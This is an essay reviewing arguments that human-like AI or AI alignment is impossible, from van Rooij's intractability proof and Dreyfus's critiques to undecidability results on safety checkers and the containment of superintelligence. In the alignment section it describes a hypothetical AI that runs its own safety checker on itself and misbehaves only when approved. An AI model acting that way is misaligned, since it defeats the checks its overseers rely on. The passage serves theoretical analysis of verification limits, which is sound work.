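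They call her task AI-by-Learning. A situation $s$ is a string of $n$ bits, and $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours. In each situation, people might display some of these behaviours, $B_s$, but not others. Ingenia can draw as many pairs of a situation and a behaviour as she has time for from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$. She has to find a program $A$, no longer than a given limit $K$, such that

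$$\Pr_{s\sim\mathcal{D}_n}\left[A(s)\in B_s\right]\ \geq\ \frac{|B_s|}{|B|}+\epsilon(n)$$

The fraction is the chance that a randomly picked behaviour is human-like, and $\epsilon(n)$ is the margin by which Ingenia's program must beat it. The margin may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than $1/n^d$ for some fixed $d$. Suppose situations are 1,000 bits long and one behaviour in four is human-like. With $d = 1$, a program that is right 25.1 per cent of the time passes. Ingenia doesn't have to find such a program reliably, since a similarly small probability of success is enough.

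The proof links this task to another, Perfect-vs-Chance, in which the data are pairs of a string $x$ and a single bit $y$. It is guaranteed that either some efficient program of limited size always predicts $y$ from $x$, or no program of that size does more than minutely better than tossing a coin. The problem is to say which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable, given standard assumptions about which problems computers can solve quickly.

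Suppose Ingenia had a fast method. Anyone could then take an instance of Perfect-vs-Chance and give her method the data, as if each $x$ were a situation and each $y$ were what a person did in it. They could test the program it returns on fresh samples, repeat this enough times, and keep the best program. If that program gets 600 out of 1,000 fresh samples right, $y$ is predictable, and the promise guarantees that a perfect program exists. If it gets about 500, $y$ is not predictable. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which nobody can do, so Ingenia has no fast method.

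Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI that engineers build in the next few decades or so is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind, or even a coherent part of one. However much AI improves, they say, it will be "off by light-years". They acknowledge that this sounds odd to people who have used a chatbot, and reply that anyone who finds an AI very human-like has not tested it critically enough.

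### Whose behaviour?

The mistake is in the words "as if". Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour, but the proof applies it to any data that some fast process could generate. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that the letter $\mathcal{D}$ stands for both. If it means the distribution of human behaviour, nobody has shown that Perfect-vs-Chance reduces to Ingenia's task, because her method might work well on people and be useless on Hirahara's strings. If $\mathcal{D}$ can be any distribution that a fast process could generate, the proof works, but it is about a method that can learn all of them. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to learn from examples.

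The proof must contain an error, because it would also rule out learning tasks that are known to be feasible. It does not depend on the data coming from people, so "human behaviour" can be replaced with any other learning task. Guerzhoy substitutes ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The proof would then show that learning to classify them is intractable, although neural networks learned to do it in 2012. He also considers the simpler task of separating images with an average brightness above 128, on a scale from 0 to 255, from those below it. The proof would imply that this is intractable too, although a learning program needs only to add up the pixels and find the threshold.

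Children pose a similar difficulty. They come to behave like the people around them within a few years, partly by observing them, and the theorem is supposed to cover every possible method. Evolution arguably supplied most of what children need in advance, but an engineer can also start with a design that suits the task, such as a convolutional network, which builds in some of the structure of images. Guerzhoy calls such a head start an inductive bias. The theorem's proof uses no facts about human behaviour, and it would need some to show that no inductive bias could suit that behaviour.

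The theorem's distributions must be ones that a fast process can generate, as a brain generates behaviour. Its defenders can say that this keeps them from being wholly arbitrary, and van Rooij has herself suggested that the restriction matters, but it excludes very little. A fast process can also generate strings that no person would ever utter, or the output of a cryptographic function designed to look random. The theorem's relevance to people depends on whether human behaviour contains a large unlearnable part of that kind, and most of what people say in a day looks nothing like it.

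Some part of what people do may still be unlearnable. A person with pencil and paper can carry out many algorithms, including some that encrypt messages. If the training data include only the results and not the working, no machine could learn to predict them. But a machine that can't predict the output of a secret code doesn't lack anything we would call intelligence, and the problem may become easy if the data include the working. Guerzhoy leaves open whether the proof can be repaired, but he thinks a repair would need a mathematical definition of "human-like", which nobody has.

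Guerzhoy's objection appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem. He places the argument in his "unlearnable" category and credits it with being precise enough to check, which most of the others are not.

Even a repaired theorem would limit AI less than the headline claim suggests. Van Rooij and colleagues write of "human(-like or -level)" AI as if the two went together, but their formula counts a behaviour as a success only if people might display it in that situation. A machine that outperformed everyone on every hard question would score badly. The theorem concerns imitation of people, so it would not apply to an AI that proves the Riemann hypothesis.

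The rest of van Rooij and her colleagues' case doesn't depend on the theorem. They object to psychologists who treat AI models as explanations of the mind, and a Radboud University news item reports a comparison with tide tables. People made tables that predicted the tides long before they knew what caused them, but even perfect tables would not have explained the tides. So the researchers could accept that AI behaves very much as people do and still deny that it tells us how people think.

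### Gambles, kettles and brains

Landgrebe and Smith argue from the mathematics of complex systems that no machine will ever have general intelligence. They contrast complex systems with "logic systems", which behave in ways that explicit equations can describe. A complex system has no stable set of possible states, and its parts change one another as they interact. They argue that such systems, including people, are non-ergodic.

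A process is ergodic, roughly, if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble from Ole Peters. In each round, a coin toss multiplies your money by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average multiplier is 1.05, so the average wealth of many players grows by 5 per cent a round. But a player who wins half the time loses about 5 per cent a round, since $\sqrt{1.5\times0.6}\approx0.949$. After twenty rounds, a player who began with £100 and won ten times has about £35, while the average across all players is about £265 because a few very lucky ones raise it.

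Landgrebe and Smith argue that models trained on past human behaviour are unreliable because of non-ergodicity. Yet the gamble is also non-ergodic, and a few lines of arithmetic describe it completely. A learning program that recorded the number by which each round multiplied a player's wealth, instead of the wealth itself, would always find the same two values, equally common. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the example is simple and doesn't generalise to real complex systems, but then something other than non-ergodicity must put those systems beyond mathematics. Their other example, a bottle of water, has the same weakness. Its molecules behave ergodically at perfect rest but not when heated, yet people can still predict fairly well when a kettle will boil.

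They also write that complex systems include "all organisms and also all of inanimate nature", and that mathematical models cannot capture their behaviour. That would include planets, which astronomers model usefully without perfect predictions, so "capture" has to mean something like "predict perfectly in every respect".

The philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport presses this point in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), where he reconstructs the argument of the book that Landgrebe and Smith's 2026 paper defends. They argue that the brain is a complex system, that nobody can build a predictive model of a complex system, and that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software. Rapaport observes that they come close to defining complex systems as systems that resist predictive modelling. Calling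 the brain a complex system then assumes much of what they set out to prove. He adds that the complex-systems experts they cite call such systems "algorithmic" and deny that they are incomprehensible.

Rapaport has two further replies. Landgrebe and Smith write that complex systems don't meet the conditions for "any known type of mathematical model", and he answers that there may be types nobody knows yet. This shows that they haven't proved a logical impossibility, but it gives little reason to expect success. His better reply, to the third premise, distinguishes emulating a brain, which means copying how it works in detail, from simulating its abilities, which only requires getting similar results by any means. Most AI researchers want to simulate. Human intelligence also covers a range, and a machine only has to fall within it.

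The paper of October 2026 answers two other objections. One appeals to the universal approximation theorem, which states that a neural network with a single hidden layer can match any continuous function on a closed and bounded region as closely as you like, if the layer is large enough. Landgrebe and Smith reply that this guarantees only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them, and that it assumes there is a fixed function to match. They are right, but they also concede that representational capacity is not the obstacle, so their argument can't be about representational capacity in Guerzhoy's terms. Nor do they say that the brain's dynamics would be uncomputable once known. That leaves their claims that the right model can't be learned and that nobody could write it by hand, neither of which follows from the mathematics of ergodicity.

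The other objection is that a powerful enough computer could simulate a brain, since brains obey physical laws. Landgrebe and Smith answer that nobody could measure the brain's starting state, and that even an exact simulation would reproduce only one trajectory of a non-ergodic system. But a person's life is also only one trajectory, so a simulation that reproduced a mathematician's next forty years would be as intelligent as she is, whether or not it could forecast anyone else's.

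Landgrebe and Smith make a stronger case about benchmarks. Leading models scored above 70 per cent on one popular programming test, but comparable models scored only about 23 per cent on a successor built from material that was harder to find in advance. As Landgrebe and Smith fairly note, the new tasks were also longer and harder. Leaked answers are a problem for any test that somebody has already solved, but not for open problems in mathematics. Nobody could have put a proof of the Riemann hypothesis into the training data, and tuning a model to please human judges doesn't help it when a computer checks each step.

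Six weeks before that proof appeared, Landgrebe and Smith had predicted that machines would not be able to cope with sequences of tokens absent from their training. A new proof is a very long sequence of this kind. They could still defend their main thesis by saying that mathematics is a logic system and that the impossibility concerns open-ended life among other people, but their prediction would still be false.

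They sometimes want more from a machine in that open-ended world than they could want from a person. Rapaport quotes their remark that self-driving cars need "the sort of reliability that can be provided by mathematical proof", which human drivers have never offered. He suggests counting serious accidents instead, and allows that a car that has fewer of them than human drivers do may still have some of a kind that people never would.

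## How did critics and AI researchers respond when the technology changed?

Like Landgrebe and Smith, earlier critics of AI added new defences as machines improved. Hubert Dreyfus, whose regress of relevance rules was a good argument against symbolic programs, wrote about AI for more than forty years. When he began, a ten-year-old could beat a well-known chess program. AI researchers also had a failed prediction to explain, because Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, had said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

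### Dreyfus at RAND

Simon also predicted that within the same decade a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of programs. In 1964 the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California, hired Dreyfus, then a young philosopher at MIT, to assess this kind of research. According to *Hubert Dreyfus* (Brey, 2001), Simon and his colleague Allen Newell vigorously criticised the resulting paper, and RAND released it over their objections.

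In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) found early success followed by unexpected difficulties in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. Government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation in ten years without getting a good translator. A leading scientist had praised a geometry program for finding a proof that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years, but Dreyfus found that the proof went back to Pappus, around AD 300. The program's author had written in 1960 that hardly any expert doubted machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory by 1963, but machines were not doing so by then.

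Dreyfus thought these difficulties arose because digital computers lack three abilities that people have. People can keep many facts vaguely in the background of their attention, tell the essential from the incidental, and tolerate ambiguity. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, jockey and past races, but it could also matter that the horse is allergic to goldenrod or that the jockey has just had a fight with the owner. A computer that checked every such possibility would never finish, and one that left some out would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person.

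He then sorted intelligent activities into four areas and said how far a digital computer could get in each.

| Area | Examples | Dreyfus's verdict in 1965 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Word-by-word translation, mazes | Programmable | Programs could already do it |
| Non-formal | Ordinary language, riddles, varied or distorted patterns | Out of reach | Neural networks on digital computers learned to do it |
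| Simple formal | Noughts and crosses, checkers | Programmable | Programs mastered it |
| Complex formal | Chess, go, theorems with no mechanical method of proof | Programmable only to a small extent | Computers beat champions at chess in 1997 and go in 2016, and AI proved famous conjectures in 2026 |

Dreyfus was wrong about chess even for the kind of program he was attacking, since Deep Blue won largely by searching an enormous number of positions. In *Alchemy and AI*, a set of course slides, Wollowski (2024) revisited the four fields that Dreyfus had called stagnant and judged that neural networks now outperformed people in all of them except problem solving. The proofs of 2026 have since weakened that exception.

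Dreyfus's diagnosis was better than his forecasts, since explicit rules never got programs very far with ordinary language. He endorsed a suggestion by the engineer Claude Shannon that such tasks might need a computer "whose natural operation is in terms of patterns, concepts, and vague similarities". That describes a neural network fairly well, but Dreyfus insisted that the machine could not be a digital computer. He granted that a digital computer could simulate a brain in principle, but said that solving the equations for even the simplest reaction in it would take far too long. Today's networks avoid this obstacle because they simulate something much simpler than brain chemistry, and that simpler system can still learn.

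### Papert's reply

Seymour Papert answered Dreyfus in a draft memo of January 1968, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. Papert (1968) separates three claims: that there is some limit to what computers can do, that AI had stagnated, and that the limit lay just beyond what programs already did. He pointed out that the first claim has no bearing on research unless somebody says where the limit is, since a machine might outperform everyone alive and still have limits.

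Dreyfus had written that no chess program could play even amateur chess. While Dreyfus's next article was in press, Papert arranged for him to play against a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and Dreyfus lost badly. A newsletter printed the game with Dreyfus's sentence about amateur chess as the only comment. Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact, not making a prediction.

Dreyfus was right that the sentence describes the programs of 1965. But the same paper puts chess among the activities that computers could manage only to a small extent, and concludes that "the boundary is near". Papert therefore asked whether Greenblatt's program was a significant development. If Dreyfus said no, because it was not a world champion, he did not disagree with researchers who hoped only for ordinary human ability. If he said yes, his way of locating the boundary had failed for chess, and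 there was no reason to trust it for translation or vision.

The reply to Dreyfus's horse race example was shorter: anyone who isn't superhumanly well informed will sometimes overlook the goldenrod too, so Dreyfus was holding machines to a standard that people don't meet.

Papert's best objection was about size. Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the small machines of the 1950s and early 1960s, and never asked what one with a million times the capacity might do. Papert took a chess player to have about 30 legal moves at each turn and a checkers player about 7. Looking six moves ahead then means examining $30^6$, or 729 million, sequences in chess and $7^6$, or about 118,000, in checkers. A computer some 6,200 times as fast could look as far ahead in chess as the old one could in checkers. Dreyfus thought that this difference in degree became a difference in kind in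 practice, but a faster computer could change it back. (Twenty years later Papert forgot his own lesson when he warned that neural networks scale badly.)

Papert was less convincing when he denied that AI was stagnating. The British mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the field in 1972 and found that no part of it had produced the major impact that researchers had promised. The computer chess champion that Simon had predicted arrived thirty years late. Crease (2019), in *Why artificial intelligence has brought scientists and philosophers together*, recalls that Simon also predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do by 1985. That prediction failed completely. In 1968, Dreyfus was a better guide than Simon to what AI would achieve in the next twenty years. But Papert was right that slow progress on small computers is very weak evidence of what computers can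 ever do.

### From rules to bodies

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus argued mainly against the assumption that all of people's knowledge can be put into formal rules. Brey explains that this was the important target because, if the assumption were true, a computer could match human behaviour even if human minds didn't follow rules. He gives the example of someone who has locked her keys in her car. Her goal isn't fixed, since she may want the keys, the car or just to get home. The list of relevant facts isn't fixed either, because she may notice only later that a window is ajar or that a wire hanger is lying in the street.

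A network that learns from examples does not need anyone to write such rules, so the argument does not apply to it directly. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, were fairly sympathetic to networks when they surveyed the field in 1988. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, they say that symbolic AI and networks had both shown promise, and that proponents of both had made exaggerated claims. Frank Rosenblatt, for example, had announced in 1959 that his perceptron was the first machine "capable of having original ideas". The brothers thought it had been too early to give up on either approach when networks lost their funding.

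Dreyfus reissued his book as *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), with a long new introduction on neural networks. He now argued that learning from examples is not enough, because any set of examples can be generalised in many ways. He thought people generalise in similar ways because they have similar bodies and needs. A network without these would generalise from similarities that mean nothing to us.

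Networks sometimes made the kind of mistake Dreyfus had described. One system learned to tell huskies from wolves with 90 per cent accuracy, but it did so by detecting snow, which was in most of the wolf pictures. A child who was afraid of wolves would probably not have made that mistake. But LLMs, which have no bodies, are trained on the writing of people who do, and they can usually tell whether "hot" on a menu means spicy. Dreyfus had identified a real weakness of networks, but he overestimated what it would take to reduce it.

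Dreyfus also never made quite clear what role he thought the body plays in intelligence. Brey distinguishes two possibilities. If Dreyfus meant that thinking always needs a body, it is a problem for the claim that paralysed people can still reason abstractly. If he meant that intelligence can develop only with the help of a body, the evidence is stronger, since children first use words and numbers for things they can see and handle. But that evidence doesn't settle whether a machine has to learn in the same way.

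By 2007 some AI researchers had sided with Dreyfus, but he was not satisfied with their work. *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (Dreyfus, 2007) discusses programs inspired by Martin Heidegger, the German philosopher who held that we know the world first by using things and only later by theorising about them. Phil Agre and David Chapman had written a program that played a video game about penguins and blocks of ice. It represented a block by its role in the action, such as something to kick, rather than as an object with a list of properties. Dreyfus admitted that Agre had in some ways understood Heidegger better than Dreyfus himself had. But the program didn't learn from experience, so only things Agre had provided for could be relevant to it. Dreyfus preferred Walter Freeman's model of the brain, in which experience changes how an animal responds without storing a description of what it has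 learned.

Wikipedia's *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence* quotes him as saying in the same year, "I figure I won and it's over—they've given up." He had won if "they" meant the people who hoped to build a mind out of explicit rules. He died in April 2017, two months before the first paper on transformers, so nobody knows what he would have said about LLMs.

### Computers that are not in the world

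Three years later, the Norwegian philosopher Fjelland took up the argument again in *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized* (2020). He begins with tacit knowledge, which people can use but cannot put into words. For example, cyclists balance by steering through slight curves that depend on their speed, but hardly any cyclist knows the formula. Dreyfus had argued that tacit knowledge could not be put into a program. Fjelland grants that AlphaGo, the neural network system that won at go in 2016, can handle it, because AlphaGo learned to judge positions even though expert players often can't explain why a position is good.

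Fjelland then changes the limit he sets on what computers can do. He says that go belongs to an idealised world like that of theoretical physics, whereas people live in a human world of bodies, practices and culture. He argues that computers "are not in the world" and will not have human-like intelligence until they grow up in a culture and act.

Fjelland supported this with examples of what computers couldn't do. He said they couldn't answer questions about causes, because finding causes requires intervening in the world, and they couldn't pass Turing's test. He asked a prize-winning chatbot called Mitsuku whose hand he would be holding if he shook its hand. Mitsuku answered and called the question dumb but couldn't explain why, which Fjelland said any child could do.

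Mitsuku mostly matched what people typed against patterns its developer had written, so its failure was poor evidence about neural networks. GPT-3 came out the same year, and today's chatbots have no trouble with the handshake. Harnad, though not an admirer of LLMs, accepts that they pass Turing's test. The model in Jaffe and Sherburn's study intervened by choosing its own experiments, though only inside computers. Fjelland also mentioned that IBM had failed to turn its quiz-winning system Watson into a super-doctor, but Microsoft's system has since diagnosed difficult cases much better than generalist physicians.

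Computers still have no childhood. But Fjelland needs a reason to think that a machine without one can't be as intelligent as a person, and most of his evidence came from tests that machines have since passed. If he now said that these machines have no real understanding, whatever they can do, he would be making Searle's kind of claim instead of his original one.

### What AI researchers did with the criticism

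MIT's AI laboratory had been hostile to Dreyfus in the 1960s, but in 1986 its graduate students invited him to give a talk. That year Rodney Brooks of MIT published a criticism of robots that plan with an internal model, on the principle that "the best model of the world is the world itself". Dreyfus had written in 1972 that the things we live among are "the world itself", not a model stored in the mind.

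AI researchers seem to have absorbed Dreyfus's ideas without crediting him, but the evidence is mixed. Dreyfus reports that Brooks credited him with being right about the importance of the body, though Brooks denied being influenced by Heidegger and may have reached the idea independently. Crease makes the broader claim that later AI developed partly by incorporating elements of Dreyfus's critique. That is plausible for some robotics but less so for neural networks, because Rosenblatt had already reasoned in the 1950s, before Dreyfus wrote his critique for RAND, that intelligent behaviour would be hard to formalise and that a machine should learn it instead.

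Brooks later built a humanoid robot called Cog with the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They hoped it would talk, handle objects and protect itself. According to Dreyfus, it achieved none of its goals and ended up in a museum. Dennett told Dreyfus that the project had been short of graduate students and that progress had been "slower than had been anticipated". Dreyfus replied that the students would have stayed if there had been real progress. This is a little unfair, since students leave for many reasons, but he was right to ask which of the project's assumptions had been wrong.

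Other problems stopped coming up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that for researchers in fields such as situated robotics, the technical frame problem "simply doesn't feature in day-to-day investigations". They were justified in dropping it because it doesn't arise for their robots, but no one ever announced a solution to the wider relevance problem. The encyclopedia's closing section on the frame problem today predates transformers, since the entry was last substantively revised in February 2016. Engineers whose models usually pick out the right facts may never have heard of the problem that the entry still presents to philosophers as open.

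Defenders of the computational theory of mind changed their position more deliberately. In *20 years after the embodied mind*, Müller (2013) asks why cognitivism, the view that thinking consists of rule-governed operations on representations, was still thriving after two decades of arguments about the body. He concludes that the arguments produced "a changing of positions rather than a refutation". Some cognitivists applied their theory only to conscious decisions. Others added a body to give the symbols meaning, or held that the brain computes without claiming that it computes over meaningful symbols.

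Müller thinks that the critics had treated three separate claims as one. The first, that thinking and the body are closely connected in people, is true. The second, that a well-designed body can greatly reduce the computing a robot needs, is often true. Some machines, for example, walk down a gentle slope with no motor or controller because of the way their legs swing. He considers the third, that nothing can think without a body, probably false, and evidence for the first two doesn't support it. He also warns against inferring that AI on computers won't work from the premise that cognitivism is false. Dreyfus made roughly that inference in 1965.

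### Refinement or evasion?

Dreyfus called symbolic AI a "degenerating research program", the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos's term for theories whose defenders keep adjusting them to explain away failures without predicting anything new. The same standard fairly applies to critics.

Dreyfus's emphasis on the body does well by this standard. His 1965 paper mentions the idea in a footnote and his 1972 book has a chapter on it, so he didn't invent it to cope with neural networks. It also led to the prediction that networks would generalise in ways people find bizarre, and some did. Fjelland's version was legitimate too, because he attached tests to it and so risked being wrong, as critics should. Machines later passed those tests, which counts against his conclusion.

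Critics sometimes have good reason to demand more after a machine succeeds. Before 1997 a reasonable person could think that chess at the highest level required general intelligence. Deep Blue showed that it didn't, so it made sense to stop treating chess as a test. The demand becomes evasive when a critic repeats it after every success and never says which result would be enough. Papert's question about Greenblatt's program is useful here, provided someone asks it before a program is built. A critic who answers that no performance would count is making a constitutive claim, and can't cite the mistakes of current machines as evidence for it.

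Optimists can protect themselves in the same way, by predicting that machines will do something eventually. In 1963 the AI researchers Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman wrote that no evidence, argument or theorem had shown an insurmountable hurdle on the way to human intelligence. Dreyfus rewrote the passage as a fifteenth-century alchemist's defence of the search for the philosopher's stone, changing little except the nouns. Simon's predictions of 1957 were much better in this respect because they named tasks and a date, so everyone could see that they had failed.

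### Which arguments people remember

In 2014 Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh tried to assess old forecasts more systematically in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. They classified predictions by type, such as a date or a general claim about AI, and by basis, such as expert judgement, a model or a philosophical argument. They examined five cases in detail, including the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that launched the field, Dreyfus's 1965 paper and Searle's Chinese room. They found the Dartmouth experts badly overconfident. Dreyfus did better, partly because he had looked at how earlier projects turned out. Searle's argument is harder to grade this way because it doesn't forecast how any machine will behave.

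How such a review judges Dreyfus depends a good deal on its date. In 2014 computers were still poor at much of what he had put in his non-formal area, so his verdict on it looked far better than it does now.

The choice of cases also matters, because famous arguments are not a random sample. Dreyfus's paper became the most requested in RAND's history, according to Fjelland, and the row over its publication no doubt helped. Papert remarked that taxi drivers and his Aunt Agatha had reached the same conclusions, but no one checks how well their views held up. Some careful criticism is little known because it was modest and correct. Around 1960 Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who worked on machine translation, reported that researchers had solved many problems, but only the easiest, and that the few remaining were very hard. He was right for decades, but few people outside the field have heard of him.

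People retell bold predictions that failed because they make good stories, and arguments that no machine could ever refute stay in textbooks as long as philosophers find them interesting. Counting the famous impossibility arguments that have collapsed therefore doesn't give the probability that the next one will.

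## What do the proofs that alignment is impossible prove?

Dreyfus and Fjelland argued mostly from what computers could not yet do, so better computers could prove them wrong. The recent arguments that AI alignment is impossible start from theorems, which no new design will refute. Some conclude from these theorems only that no program can judge the safety of every other program, while others conclude that safe AI is logically impossible. The stronger conclusions need premises that the theorems don't supply.

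### A checker that would know too much

Imagine a perfect safety checker. You give it the code of any AI system and the input that the system will receive. After a finite time it tells you, always correctly, whether the system will ever do some forbidden thing, such as send a message calling for violence. A blog post, *The hard problem of hard alignment* (2023), uses an example like this to show that no such checker can exist. The argument has four steps:

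1. Take any program T and any input to it. Whether T will eventually stop on that input is the halting problem, which, as Turing proved, no program can solve in every case.
2. Write an agent that runs T on that input inside itself, doing nothing else, and sends the violent message once T has stopped.
3. If T stops, the agent sends the message. If T runs for ever, the agent never reaches its second instruction.
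4. The checker's verdict on the agent therefore reveals whether T stops. T could be any program, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Suppose T is the program that stops only if it finds a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis. The agent is safe if and only if the hypothesis is true. Before November 2026, a checker that could certify this agent as safe would have had to prove the hypothesis, which no one had done.

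Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, describe a more direct trick. Their AI contains a copy of the checker and runs that copy on the AI's own code. The AI then misbehaves if the checker approves it and behaves impeccably if the checker rejects it. Turing's proof about halting uses the same idea.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can check every program for a forbidden act, whichever act is chosen. Let $\varphi_x$ be the function that program number $x$ computes, which is undefined for inputs on which the program never stops. Let $P$ be any set of such functions that includes at least one and leaves out at least one. Rice's theorem states that no algorithm can decide, for every $x$, whether $\varphi_x \in P$.

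The proof generalises the trick with the agent. Suppose that a program which never outputs anything counts as safe, and let $q$ be any unsafe program. Build a program that first runs T and then behaves like $q$. It is unsafe if T stops, and otherwise it never outputs anything, which is safe. (If never outputting anything counts as unsafe, let $q$ be a safe program instead.)

Rice's theorem covers only what a program does, not the text of its code. A checker can read the code and easily tell whether it has fewer than 100 lines or contains an instruction to open a network connection.

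### Who concluded what

As with halting, a guarantee may be possible for a particular program even though no checker works for every program. *The hard problem of hard alignment* blurs this distinction when it says that even preventing violent sentences is impossible, although it also recommends work that reduces the risk.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, draw the stronger conclusion that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible in principle. A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any person, and containing it means stopping it from acting whenever it would harm people. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) makes a similar leap, from the theorems of Gödel and Turing to the claim that any sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably. Melo and colleagues,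 who first published their argument in 2024, draw almost the opposite lesson, that engineers should build the guarantees in from the start.

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes the boldest claim, that perfect safety through machine learning is "logically impossible", and supports it with five "pillars of impossibility". *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) argues more carefully that a procedure for certifying alignment over an open-ended range of inputs must sometimes be wrong or slow. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) extends the argument to systems that rewrite themselves, and concludes that nobody can certify lasting safety for an AI until it has stopped changing.

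### Designers can choose their program

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge answered Alfonseca and colleagues within two months. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Engineers likewise need to understand the program they are about to run, not every possible program, and they have proved, for example, that an operating system does what its specification requires.

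Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this objection and added the assumption that a superintelligence can simulate any Turing machine and that its input may include anything such a machine could run. Their reply is partly right, because if an AI runs whatever program its user submits, no algorithm can tell for every submission whether harm will follow, even though the AI itself is one fixed program.

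An AI that can run any program doesn't have to do so. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and eraser is in effect a universal machine. CSER replies that people don't carry out arbitrary programs, because they do things for reasons, and that designers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. Today's coding agents run programs constantly, so developers have hardly taken that option. But a time limit on each run is enough to remove the halting problem.

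Alfonseca and colleagues also concede that nobody has proved that opening an app on a phone can't set off a nuclear war, and that we use our phones anyway. They doubt that we could be as relaxed about a superintelligence. They seem right, but the reason is what a superintelligence might be able and inclined to do, and we can't learn that from computability theory.

Alfonseca and colleagues use busy beavers to illustrate how hard containment would be. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that starts on a blank tape, eventually stops, and leaves more marks than any other machine with the same number of states. Finding it requires knowing which machines never stop, and no algorithm can determine this for every number of states. When they wrote, about 40 machines with five states were still unresolved. In 1990 the computer scientist Allen Brady had predicted that nobody would ever prove the answer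 for five states.

Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) proved the value in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, and a computer checked every step of the proof. They reduced nearly 17 trillion possible machines to 181,385,789 that needed attention, then determined whether each one stops. Methods that each covered a large family of machines settled all but 13. Those 13 needed individual proofs, including one for a machine that settles into a loop only after more than $5.41 \times 10^{51}$ steps.

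People can therefore settle every case in a very large collection even though no method settles all cases. But they may not always succeed. Blanchard and colleagues found six-state machines that seemed to pose hard unsolved mathematical problems. They also mention a machine with 748 states that stops if and only if the standard axioms of set theory are inconsistent. If those axioms are consistent, Gödel's theorem implies that no proof from them can show that this machine runs for ever.

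CSER says that writing a program whose behaviour is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. That is true of the 748-state machine, but people found the troublesome six-state machines by listing all the machines of that size, not by designing them. Nobody writes a neural network's weights by hand either. Its developers have one particular program to check, as CSER says, but nobody wrote that program to be easy to check.

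### A checker can be too strict

Rice's theorem allows a checker that approves only programs it can prove harmless and rejects all others. A crude one could approve a program only if its code contains no loops or other repetition and no instruction from a list of dangerous ones. Such a checker can avoid approving any unsafe program, but if it always gives an answer, it must reject infinitely many safe ones. If it rejected only finitely many, someone could make it perfect by adding a list of exceptions, and the theorem rules out a perfect checker.

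This makes one of Alfonseca and colleagues' warnings less alarming. They say that in the best case we have to accept "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in deciding whether a machine is harmful. But a checker can be strict enough that all its errors are false alarms, so it rejects some useful software but lets nothing harmful through.

Gumbau Mezquita discusses proof-carrying code, in which an AI must attach a proof of safety to each action it proposes. The checker can then be simple and fast, but the AI can't take a safe action if the proof would be too long. Alfonseca and colleagues reject formal verification, the practice of proving properties of programs, because it works only for restricted programs, and they think problems such as epidemics and climate change need unrestricted ones. They don't explain why designing a vaccine would require a program with no limit on its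 running time.

### Ten to the power of 5,000 prompts

An LLM that reads at most 1,000 tokens and then writes at most 1,000 more always stops. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to such a model, as Agarwal acknowledges for today's LLMs in general. If a program could judge each answer, one could in principle check the model by trying every prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of prompts of full length is

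$$(10^5)^{1000} = 10^{5000}$$

The observable universe contains about $10^{80}$ atoms. If every atom had tested $10^{18}$ prompts a second since the Big Bang, the total would still be less than $10^{116}$. So although the question is decidable, trying every prompt is not a practical way to answer it.

Even a system that runs indefinitely is decidable if its memory is limited. Suppose it has $N$ possible states, and its current state determines what it does next. After at most $N$ steps it must return to an earlier state, and from then on it repeats itself, so a checker that watches it for $N$ steps will have seen everything it will ever do.

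Gumbau Mezquita objects that finite machines don't solve the problem. In 1950 Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can decide, for every statement in a standard logical language, whether it holds in all finite structures. He described a machine's run as a grid of moments and tape cells, so that some finite grid fits the description if and only if the machine stops. Gumbau Mezquita infers that nobody can certify a safety property across all possible finite hardware.

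The inference is correct, but an operator with one data centre doesn't need a guarantee that covers all possible data centres. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that any single finite case is decidable, but argues that an AI does need the universal guarantee. That argument depends on the claim that the AI might modify itself into any of the other cases.

### Hard in the worst case

A checker could analyse the network's weights instead of trying every prompt. The relevant theorems are then about computation time rather than undecidability. They imply that, under a standard assumption, no fast method of analysis works for every network.

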